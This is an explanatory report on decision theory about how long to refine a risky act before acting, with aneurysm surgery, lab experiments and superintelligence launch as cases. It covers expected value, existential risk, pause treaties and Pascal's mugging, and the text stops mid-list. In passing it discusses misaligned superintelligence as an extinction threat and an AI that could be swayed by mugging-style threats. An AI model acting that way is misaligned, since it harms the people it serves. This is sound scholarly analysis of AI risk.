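# Astronomical stakes, small chances of error, and when to stop refining before acting

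## What is being decided, and which terms does the question need?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Most of it concerns what to do, such as which treatment to give or which investment to make. A smaller part concerns when to act. In these problems, an act might go badly wrong and more preparation would make that less likely, but preparation takes time, and delay usually has a downside. So at any given moment the choice is between acting now, with the remaining chance of failure, and preparing longer.

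In this report, *refinement* means the work done before acting, and an act's *residual error* means the probability that it would go wrong if done now, after all the refinement so far. People worry little about residual error when a failure would do little harm, but even a tiny residual error looks serious when a failure would be enormous. The question is whether it follows that refinement should go on until there is no error left to remove.

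A man has an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of the main artery through his abdomen. If it bursts, he will very probably die. A surgeon can repair it, but the repair kills a small share of patients. He can have the operation now, or wait for a better technique and risk a rupture in the meantime.

A laboratory is about to run a kind of experiment that nobody has run before, say one that gives a microbe properties not found in nature. The staff think it is safe. They could spend another month working on containment and checking their reasoning. The delay would mostly mean an extra month of salaries, idle equipment, and later results.

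A developer is ready to launch a superintelligent system, meaning an AI far more capable than people in practically every field. It might cure most diseases if it works as intended, but it might kill everyone if it doesn't. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the decision whether to launch with risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die.

The laboratory differs from the other two cases because a failure there would be a catastrophe, while waiting would cost money. The patient could lose his life either by having the operation or by waiting.

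### Expected value and stakes

Comparing acting now with acting later requires a single scale for both. The usual scale is expected value, which Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. These values come from a *utility function*, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. Under expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice, one should prefer the option with the highest expected value.

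In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a cook is deciding whether to crack one more egg, which may be rotten, into an omelette. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a large omelette is worth 8, a small one 6 and a ruined one 0. If the chance that the egg is rotten is *p*, adding it has an expected value of 8(1 − *p*), which is more than the certain 6 from leaving it out if *p* is below 25%.

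Utility need not be proportional to the thing being counted. Suppose someone with forty years left to live can flip a coin that gives them eighty years on heads and kills them immediately on tails. Their expected remaining lifespan is forty years whether or not they flip, but few people would accept the flip, as Bostrom points out. Refusing is consistent with a utility function that values eighty years at less than twice as much as forty. The values in the rest of this section are utilities, so a loss of 2,000 is exactly twice as bad as a loss of 1,000.

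Now let *R* be the value if the act goes right and *W* the value if it goes wrong. The *stakes*, *S*, are the difference between them, *R* − *W*. If the residual error is *e*, the expected value of acting is

(1 − *e*)*R* + *eW* = *R* − *eS*.

In words, the possibility of error takes *eS* off the value of a success. With stakes of 1,000,000 and a residual error of 2%, that is 20,000. (Real failures come in degrees, of course. One number for "wrong" is a simplification, and a harmless one as long as it stands for the average failure.)

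### Making it safer and learning how safe it is

Refinement can serve two purposes, which Bostrom distinguishes in the case of AI. Safety work can make the system less likely to do harm, and it can provide information about the system that helps the people in charge judge whether to launch it. Similarly, a surgeon can practise a new technique to make an operation safer, or order a scan to find out how dangerous the operation already is.

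Information reduces harm indirectly, by changing what people decide to do. Suppose 1,000 patients face an average risk of 2% from an operation, so we would expect 20 of them to die. A scan sorts them into 800 whose risk is 0.5% and 200 whose risk is 8%. We would now expect 4 deaths in the first group and 16 in the second, which is still 20 in total. If the surgeon operates on everybody regardless, the scan saves nobody. It helps only if some of the 200 hold off on surgery, and how much it helps then depends on what their disease does to them in the meantime.

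Checking can also raise the estimated risk, so it won't always be reassuring. For each of those 200 patients, the estimate was 2% before checking and 8% afterwards.

A safety test can be decent at catching a terrible system but nearly useless for telling a fairly risky system from one twice as risky. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails a safety test with a probability equal to its true chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time. Someone who initially thought a system equally likely to be either kind would, after seeing it pass, be only about 53% confident that it was the safer kind. If the alternatives were 10% and 95%, a pass would raise that confidence from 50% to about 95%.

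### When does another week pay?

Start with the simpler job, making the act safer, and let time come in weeks. A week of refinement lowers the residual error by some amount, and that fall multiplied by the stakes is what the week saves. The week also has a cost. So the basic condition is: continue while

(fall in error this week) × (stakes) > (cost of this week).

Suppose an error would lose 1,000,000 units of value, and each week spent refining the decision loses 3,000. The chance of error starts at 2%, and successive weeks of work lower it to 1%, 0.5% and 0.25%. These weeks reduce the expected loss by 10,000, 5,000 and 2,500. Only the first two reductions exceed 3,000, so one stops after the second week and acts with a 0.5% chance of error.

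| Weeks of refinement | Residual error | Expected loss from error | Cost of the weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 13,000 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 6,000 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 2,500 | 9,000 | 11,500 |

In the row for two weeks, the remaining expected loss is 5,000. A third week would remove half of that, but it would add a loss of 3,000, so it would have to remove more than 60% to be worthwhile. The decision depends on how much of the remaining danger another week would remove, so a remaining one-in-200 chance of disaster is not enough reason to continue.

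The condition covers only the next week, which is enough if each week saves less than the week before. If a week of little progress might come before a breakthrough, later weeks matter too, and the mathematics of *stopping rules* (rules for whether to continue or act in each state of the evidence) exists partly to handle such cases. Here, a breakthrough that took two weeks or more would not justify waiting, because two more weeks would lose 6,000 and removing all the error would save only 5,000.

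The same comparison applies to learning how safe the act is, except that the week's saving is the expected gain from being able to cancel or postpone the act if the news is bad.

### Where the cost of a week comes from

The figure of 3,000 was arbitrary. In real cases, much of the downside of waiting is danger, which the *hazard rate* measures. This is the chance per unit of time that a loss happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 2.5% a year, the average wait before the loss is forty years.

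*Safety of Men With Small and Medium Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms Under Surveillance* (Oliver-Williams, Sweeting and colleagues, 2019) followed 18,652 men in the English screening programme. Among those whose aneurysm measured 5.0 to 5.4 centimetres, just below the size at which the programme refers men for treatment, the rupture rate was 0.40% a year. About 1.4% of British patients die in hospital after a planned repair.

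The 0.40% risk of waiting recurs every year, whereas the operation's 1.4% risk comes only once. Waiting therefore looks much safer over one year, but after three and a half years its risk has also added up to about 1.4%. Leone, Broda and colleagues (2023) write in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Incidence of Rupture, Repair, and Death* that the surgeon's aim is to repair an aneurysm when the risk of rupture exceeds the risk of repair. That rule is sensible, but it is incomplete unless it specifies the period over which the risks are compared.

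Bostrom uses *state risk* for danger that comes from being in a situation and grows with the time spent there. *Transition risk*, or step risk, comes from making a change. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* illustrates state risk with an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody deflects it. For the patient, rupture is a state risk and death from surgery is a transition risk. The residual error of an act is a transition risk, and exposure to state risk is one disadvantage of taking time to refine the act.

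One reason to wait, even if the accumulated state risk overtakes the risk of the operation in a few years, is that the patient may never need the operation. Of the 980 men who died while under surveillance, only 29 died of a rupture. A man who would have died of something else at eighty anyway gains nothing from risky surgery at seventy. Earlier randomised trials, which Oliver-Williams and colleagues cite in support of the present threshold, found surveillance as safe as early surgery for aneurysms under 5.5 centimetres.

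The hazard rises as an aneurysm grows, though. Leone and colleagues quote estimates of the chance of rupture over three years: 2.2% for aneurysms of 5.5 to 6 centimetres, 6.0% for those up to 7, and 18.4% for anything larger, or roughly 0.7%, 2% and 6.5% a year. These figures are less certain than those for small aneurysms, because patients whose large aneurysms go unrepaired are often too ill for surgery. But the trend is clear enough, and it means that a year of waiting that carried little risk at 5 centimetres can be very dangerous at 7.

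Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a society is not safe standing still if some risky technology already exists. New technology may then lower the total danger as well as add to it. Economists, they say, have often modelled technology as if waiting were safe and all the risk came from acting.

Delay has another drawback, even if nothing goes wrong during it, because the benefits arrive later. *Time discounting* means counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. At 3% a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's models, a benefit a hundred years away counts for about a twentieth of the same benefit today. This rate reflects only impatience. The chance of not living to see the benefit is already in the hazard rate, so including it in the discount rate would count it twice. Discounting can push the decision either way, because it shrinks far-future stakes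 but also makes postponing a success worse.

### Whose losses count?

The size of the stakes also depends on who is included in them. A *person-affecting* view, in the sense that matters most for timing, counts only the interests of people who exist. An *impersonal* view counts everyone who might come to exist. (Philosophers draw the line in several places, and some person-affecting views also take in people who will exist whatever one does.)

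Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* shows how much the value of a donation can depend on whether we take an impersonal or a person-affecting view. A donor can give $4,500 to a malaria charity and save a child who then lives another 70 years, or give it to a group working against nuclear war and raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival means a hundred quadrillion future lives of 70 years each, the second gift adds ten lives, or 700 years, in expectation. On an impersonal view that adds up years of good life, it does ten times as much good as the first. On a person-affecting view, almost all of those 700 years belong to people who need never exist, so they don't count in the same way.

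Counting more people raises the stakes, but that alone doesn't settle how long to refine, because the answer also depends on whether the cost of a week stays the same. In the laboratory's case it does, because the cost is salaries. If the stakes in the weekly example are ten times larger, at 10,000,000, while a week still costs 3,000 and the error keeps halving, refinement is worth continuing for six weeks instead of two, and one acts with about 0.03% of error left.

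But suppose a week's delay loses a fraction of the stakes, because waiting can lose the same thing that a failure would, or because the whole prize arrives a week later. Then the loss from waiting also rises tenfold, to 30,000, and one still stops after the second week, with a 0.5% chance of error left. If each period of waiting loses a fraction *k* of the stakes, the condition for continuing becomes (fall in error) × *S* > *kS*. *S* cancels, so however large the stakes are, another period is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of error by more than *k*.

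The value of *k* can be almost anything. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that each second's delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies forgoes about 10<sup>29</sup> possible human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses only a tiny fraction of the total. He estimated that cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Leaving aside other dangers during the delay, that makes *k* less than one in a billion per year.

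The calculation comes out very differently for people now alive. In the figures Bostrom uses for his later paper, they have about forty years left on average, which means a 2.5% risk of death each year. If a successful launch would have saved them, and the remaining chance of error is already low, a year of refinement must lower that chance by about 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. The stakes are huge in both calculations, but the share lost to a year's delay differs by a factor of more than twenty million.

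## Why would enormous payoffs make any remaining chance of error unacceptable?

If a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the future's value, almost any safety work looks worth waiting for. Bostrom made this argument in *Astronomical Waste*, and much of the later case for patience uses the same arithmetic.

He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. With very advanced technology, he supposed, the resources around one star could power computers performing 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>, so each star could support 10<sup>25</sup> simulated people at a time, and the whole supercluster 10<sup>38</sup>. If each of them lives for a hundred years, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives, which is how he arrived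 at his figure of 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second.

Some readers won't believe that a simulation can be a person. Bostrom's second estimate counts only biological humans, ten billion around each star, and still comes to more than 10<sup>13</sup> lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that the chance of ever settling the supercluster matters far more than the date, because galaxies last so long. This holds even though settling it one second sooner would add more lives than any charity could hope to save. He wrote that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. His paper doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the future lasts a billion years and every year of it is equally good, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of its value. Raising the chance of having that future by one percentage point gains 1% of its value. If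 the future lasts several billion years, the delay worth accepting is several times longer. The number of lives cancels out of the comparison, as the stakes did earlier.

Bostrom was writing about *existential risk*, the risk of something that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He wrote that reducing this risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare. The percentage point of reduction has to be a net gain, so a century of safety work that removes one point of risk from a new technology achieves nothing if the world faces an extra point of risk from other causes in the meantime.

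Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts that Bostrom later turned this conclusion into a rule of thumb called *maxipok*. The rule is that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Taken literally, maxipok ranks any reduction in the chance of catastrophe above any improvement in how things go if catastrophe is avoided, so the remaining chance of error is all that counts.

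MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, object that this makes sense only if nearly all possible futures are either close to ideal or close to worthless. They imagine that the world's governments could merge into one strong government, which would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0% but also lock in authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. The future's expected value is 99% of its full worth without the merger and 95% with it, yet Maxipok recommends the merger. Similarly, if removing the last 1% chance of error makes a success 5% worse, the refinement does more harm than good, however large the future is.

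### Low bars and ruin

Two other arguments for extreme caution don't depend on galaxy-scale payoffs. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) states a principle of risk management that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before one can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of human extinction from AI as fearmongering.

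The principle implies that the two sides of such a debate face different burdens of proof. People who want to dismiss a possible catastrophe need much better evidence than people who worry about it, because wrongly dismissing it could mean losing everything, while needless worry wastes some effort. Criminal courts similarly place the heavier burden on the prosecution because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one.

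The principle is about which risks deserve attention, and it doesn't imply that nobody should ever run them. Price himself suggests an acceptable level of risk above zero. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and, he assumes, about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every ten million flights. He offers that rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy the species. By his principle, the limit should presumably be far lower, since a plane crash kills at most a few hundred people.

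Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) go further in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Their argument starts from *ruin*, a loss that can't be recovered. A gambler who has lost everything, for example, can't keep playing to win it back.

Someone who runs a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin will very probably survive it. But if that risk was reasonable, so is the next one, and the one after that. The chance of surviving *n* such risks is (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 of them and above 99% after 50,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that wherever there is a genuine risk of total ruin, we should treat the ruin as if it were inevitable.

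They add that ruin lasts forever, which makes the harm infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis no longer applies where ruin is possible.

The principle would forbid almost everything if it covered every danger, so its proponents restrict it to harm that can spread through a whole system. A pedestrian who crosses the road at the wrong moment dies, but nobody else does. A small nuclear programme could have a terrible accident, but the damage would be local, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. They apply the principle to genetically modified crops because these can spread and crossbreed with wild plants, and nobody could then recall them. That classification is much more open to dispute than the mathematics. Critics say such caution would paralyse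 us, but proponents reply that progress has mostly come from tinkering in which mistakes stay small.

The argument from repetition works well against a habit of running small risks of ruin, but it applies less to an act that happens only once. Even repeated risks needn't add up to certain ruin if they shrink fast enough. If the first risk is one in 10,000 and each later one is half the one before, the total never exceeds two in 10,000.

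A more serious difficulty is that waiting can also end in ruin. A civilisation that stands still and faces the same small chance every year of being destroyed by an asteroid strike or a nuclear war will eventually be destroyed too. If ruin is infinitely bad and both acting and waiting carry some chance of it, both have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses doesn't help us choose between them. We would have to estimate which is more likely to end in ruin, and the infinity was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

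For dangers that already exist, Taleb and colleagues recommend removing the cause rather than trying to ward off the threat, because protective measures can create new threats. That is sensible when the cause is something people can stop doing, but it doesn't help against an asteroid.

### How much risk do cautious people accept?

The physicist Adrian Kent has proposed one of the strictest numerical limits. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. There had been speculation that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of hypothetical matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this over the collider's ten-year life was below two in a hundred million, and called that safe. (The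 figure was an upper bound. If current physics is right, the true risk is zero.)

Kent multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He derived a better limit from British rules on radioactive waste, which by his reading forbid a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Scaling that to the world's population gives a limit of about 10<sup>−15</sup> per year. Also counting the people who might live during the Earth's remaining billion years lowers it to 10<sup>−22</sup>. Kent thought the acceptable risk should be well below even these figures.

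He conceded that it was partly fair to object that this leaves out the benefits. An experiment might have a small chance of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that chance need not be small compared with 10<sup>−15</sup>. The main weakness of his arithmetic is that it derives a limit from the harm alone, which is not enough to determine whether a particular risk is worth running.

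In AI, the most far-reaching proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. MIRI's technical governance team wrote *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the book's website. The treaty would ban developing superintelligence everywhere, and its closing article gives it "unlimited duration".

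MIRI notes that this phrase doesn't necessarily make the ban permanent, because treaties often have no expiry date and can still end. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains the same phrase. Under the draft, the parties would review the treaty every three years, and a country could leave on twelve months' notice if it first gave up or disabled its large clusters of AI chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later version from the same team, explains why the halt might have to last for decades. The team thinks that alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people actually want, is probably hard, and that it is difficult to be confident in any solution. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Since nobody knows how much work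 is needed, they want an agreement that could last a long time, even if leaders later decide that a shorter halt will do. They also expect governments to need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power, even if alignment turns out to be easy.

Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but they don't say what chance would be acceptable. Their suggested conditions for lifting the halt include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that its methods work. These conditions are demanding, but people could meet them without proving that nothing can go wrong. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise states that the agreement's main purpose is to reduce the risk of extinction.

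Few authors defend the literal claim that no chance of error is tolerable. Even Taleb and colleagues ask only for "near-certainty" about safety, and Bostrom's exchange rate implies that a year's delay is not worth it if it reduces risk by much less than one in a billion.

### The argument in six premises

It is still worth setting out the strongest case for refining almost without end, because people who reject it do so for quite different reasons. It needs six premises:

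1. The value of a success grows in proportion to the size of the future that it makes possible.
2. Very small differences in probability count in full. Removing a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is worth a billionth of everything.
3. We can estimate differences that small.
4. More refinement keeps lowering the chance of error.
5. Waiting costs little compared with what refinement gains.
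6. Whoever waits will still be the one who decides afterwards.

If all six are true, one should go on refining until the remaining error is almost unimaginably small.

The first two premises do most of the work in making tiny improvements look important. A one-in-a-quadrillion better chance of a future with 10<sup>38</sup> lives is worth 10<sup>23</sup> lives in expectation. One can accept the first premise without the second, though. Someone might agree that a future with a thousand times as many happy people is a thousand times as good, and still refuse to let one-in-a-quadrillion chances govern what they do. (Philosophers discuss this worry under the name Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.)

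The third premise is about what we can know. A change in procedure might lower a risk by one in a billion without anybody being able to tell. The fourth premise fails if the checks stop finding problems, or if the remaining ones only show up in use.

The fifth premise depends partly on whose losses count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom allowed that someone who cares mainly about existing people has to balance safety against speed, because those people must live long enough to benefit. He gave that view much more attention in his 2026 paper on timing. The sixth is false if a less careful rival will act while the careful party waits.

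Most people who say that safety matters more than speed need much less than these six premises. Suppose ten more years of work would lower the chance of error from 5% to 4%. At Bostrom's exchange rate, the work gains a hundredth of the future's value and the delay loses about a hundred-millionth, so the gain is a million times the loss. The work would still be worth the delay even if we had overestimated the length of the future by a factor of a thousand and had only a rough idea of how much the error would fall. This calculation uses only ordinary probabilities, and it requires refinement to keep working for only ten years.

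If no remaining chance of error is acceptable, that must hold even when the chance is already tiny. Suppose the future will last a billion years, there are no rivals, and the chance of error starts at 5% and halves with every decade of work, indefinitely. After 220 years it is down to about one in 84 million. Another decade would reduce it by about one in 170 million, but the delay would lose one part in 100 million of the future, so it is better to act. Even under these assumptions, there is a point at which to stop. There always will be if delay loses some value and the error removed by each further round of work keeps shrinking towards zero.

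### How large is the future?

The case for waiting 220 years depends on the future lasting a billion years. The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether people who think the world is very dangerous are justified in expecting a future that long.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses a model in which every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*, the next with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Adding up the centuries gives the expected value of the future:

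*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + ... = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries like this one. At 20%, it is worth four.

Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival secures this century's value and the prospect of all the later ones, which together are worth *v*/*r*. The expected gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which does not depend on *r*. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating it would gain only *v*, because each later century would still carry the same risk.

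If reductions are measured in percentage points instead of fractions, they are worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01*v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century of human existence and *r* is the risk per century. If the risk is 1%, that cut eliminates this century's risk and is worth one century of human existence. If the risk is 20%, it is worth only five years. Bostrom's figure for one percentage point was over ten million years.

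The assumption that every century is equally good is a strong one. If people settle other planets, later centuries could hold far more people. Thorstad therefore lets the value of each century grow with the square of the number of centuries elapsed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about five million centuries like the present one if the risk per century is 0.02%. At 20%, though, it is worth only four and a half, because humanity probably won't survive to see much of the growth. If value grows with the cube instead, the figure at 20% is about sixty. In the original model, where every century is equally good, even a 90% cut in the risk for every century is worth only 45 centuries if that risk starts at 20%.

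### Are we living through an unusually dangerous period?

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay this high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through this period, the risk falls and a very long future becomes likely. Reducing the danger now would then be worth far more than *fv*.

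Thorstad works out what must be true for this reply to succeed. He assumes that the perilous period lasts *N* centuries, with a 20% risk in each, and that the risk then falls permanently to a lower level. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 50 perilous centuries |
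|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The values are high only if the perilous period is short and the risk afterward is very low. If the danger lasts for fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, so making one of those centuries a little safer achieves very little.

One suggested reason to expect such a fall is that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad points out that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. A united humanity would therefore have at most twenty times as many people to protect as one of these countries has, and he thinks a twentyfold increase in the motive for caution is far too small to produce such a fall.

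Another suggestion, from economics, is that societies should spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. An earlier paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner showed that this could drive the risk towards zero. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

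Settling other planets would help against natural disasters, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts natural existential risk at only one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A colony on Mars would be poor protection against a hostile superintelligence.

These objections show that the fall in risk is far from assured, but they don't rule it out. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that one would have to be almost certain that risk will never get close to zero to deny that reducing it has enormous value. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that two perilous centuries will lead to a safe future of a billion years. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160,000 centuries if that happens, so its expected value is 1,600 centuries. That is still enormous, but nearly all of it now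 comes from a possibility that is 99% likely not to occur, so the argument depends more heavily on the premise that small probabilities count in full.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a similar point by asking how long our influence lasts. His paper *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines the objection that we can't predict the far future well enough for it to guide what we do now. (Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very long run.) In the example that the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes, a donor can spend a million dollars either on public health in poor countries, gaining 10,000 years of healthy life, or on preventing pandemics, in the hope of averting an existential catastrophe.

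The value of the second gift depends on how long its effect lasts, and later events can cancel that effect. Humanity might survive the pandemic and then die out from another cause. If the pandemic had wiped humanity out, another civilisation might eventually have taken its place. If such events have a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the effect lasts a million years on average. A percentage point of risk would then be worth a delay of about ten thousand years. That is a thousandth of the delay implied by Bostrom's figures, but still far longer than any delay people are seriously proposing. Tarsney found that the case for influencing the far future mostly holds up against this objection, but that much of the expected value may come from very small probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

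### A dangerous present makes waiting dangerous

Thorstad sets aside the argument that risk will fall because AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the other dangers. This argument matters most for the timing of superintelligence because, if it is right, a successful launch would secure the whole of a long, safe future, and the stakes would be astronomical.

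An enormous payoff raises the stakes of waiting as well as the stakes of error. If success would end the dangerous period, every year of refinement is another year spent in it. At a risk of 20% per century, each decade of waiting carries a risk of about 2.2%. If the chance of error starts at 5% and halves every decade, the first decade of work removes 2.5 percentage points, slightly more than the danger it adds. The second would remove only 1.25 points. With the same future at stake either way, one should therefore act after ten years, with a 2.5% chance of error, instead of after 220 years, with a chance of one in 84 million.

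The wait is about as short if the risk stays at 20% per century after a success. The future then lasts only about five centuries on average, so delaying all the benefits by a decade loses around 2% of them.

When the background risk is lower, it makes sense to refine for longer before acting. If success would remove only the risk of natural catastrophe, which Ord puts at one in 10,000 per century, one should refine for 120 years and then act with about a one-in-82,000 chance of error.

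In this calculation, only the dangers that an earlier success would have prevented count against delay. Much of what pessimists fear in the coming century is misaligned AI, and if nobody else is going to build it, holding back a launch avoids that risk for as long as the wait lasts. Some other dangers might pass by a certain date whether or not anyone launches anything, so waiting wouldn't prolong them.

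## Should a tiny probability of a vast payoff decide what we do?

The case for refining almost without end assumes that very small differences in probability count in full. Multiplying a one-in-a-quadrillion (10<sup>−15</sup>) chance of extinction by 10<sup>38</sup> future lives gives an expected loss so large that hardly any amount of checking seems too much. Many people find no error in the multiplication but still don't believe the answer. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a thought experiment in which a thief uses the same kind of calculation.

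### The mugger

The thief first appears in Yudkowsky (2007), *Pascal's Mugging*, as a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for enormous numbers, 3↑↑3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, or about 7.6 trillion. The next step, 3↑↑↑3, is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, containing about 7.6 trillion 3s, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

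The stranger is obviously lying, but you still have to decide how unlikely the threat is. One respectable way of assigning probabilities starts from Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. In Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, the starting probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra binary digit in the shortest computer program that describes it. Describing magic powers and other universes takes a long program, so the threat starts with a tiny probability. But the number of victims adds hardly anything to the program, because 3↑↑↑↑3 can be specified in a few symbols. The stranger can therefore raise the payoff much faster than the longer description lowers the probability. Yudkowsky points out that even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by it would leave a number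 of practically the same size.

He was thinking about how to design an AI. A person would laugh and walk on, but an AI that followed this method strictly would let such threats override everything else in its calculations. He had no solution, but said he would rather doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that a chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal: if Pascal hands over the 10 livres in his wallet, the mugger will bring him 20,000 tomorrow. Pascal declines because he thinks the man is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100. That is a good reply as long as the probability of delivery falls faster than the promised sum grows.

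The mugger then says he has magic powers that let him keep any promise, however big. Pascal puts the chance that this is true and that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. He values the money in his wallet at one happy day, and he thinks that twice as many happy days are twice as good. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, against a loss of one, so he hands over the wallet.

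In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), Balfour gets the same result without magic. A mugger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The mugger says that humanity could last another billion years with a billion people alive at any time, which comes to about ten quadrillion lives. He claims that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that would kill everyone, and that the brewery makes the only vaccine but is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal puts the probability of the plague at one in a billion and, if the plague is real, the probability of the rest of the story at one in a million. Buying the pint therefore has a 10<sup>−15</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>16</sup> lives, or ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out early anyway. That reduces the expected gain to a tenth of a life, which is still about 2,000 days for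 the price of a pint.

Balfour's story describes the kind of future that people who work on existential risk describe, with far fewer lives than Bostrom's 10<sup>38</sup>. Refusing to believe in magic is therefore not enough to answer the mugger's argument.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that every alternative to expected value for dealing with tiny probabilities has serious drawbacks. In their example, you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on.

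| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10<sup>100</sup> | 90% |
| 693 | 10<sup>693</sup> | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10<sup>4,603</sup> | 1% |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | less than 1 in 10<sup>21</sup> |

Suppose you are certain to live one more year, and you can repeatedly trade for a ticket that offers ten times as many years but cuts your remaining chance of getting them by a thousandth. No single trade looks foolish. But after 50,000 trades you have practically no chance of living another day, and giving up a certain year of life for that last ticket does look foolish.

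Any theory of how good uncertain options are must have at least one of these properties:

- It is *reckless* if, for any finite payoff *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite payoff *y* such that getting *y* with probability *p* is better than getting *x* for certain.
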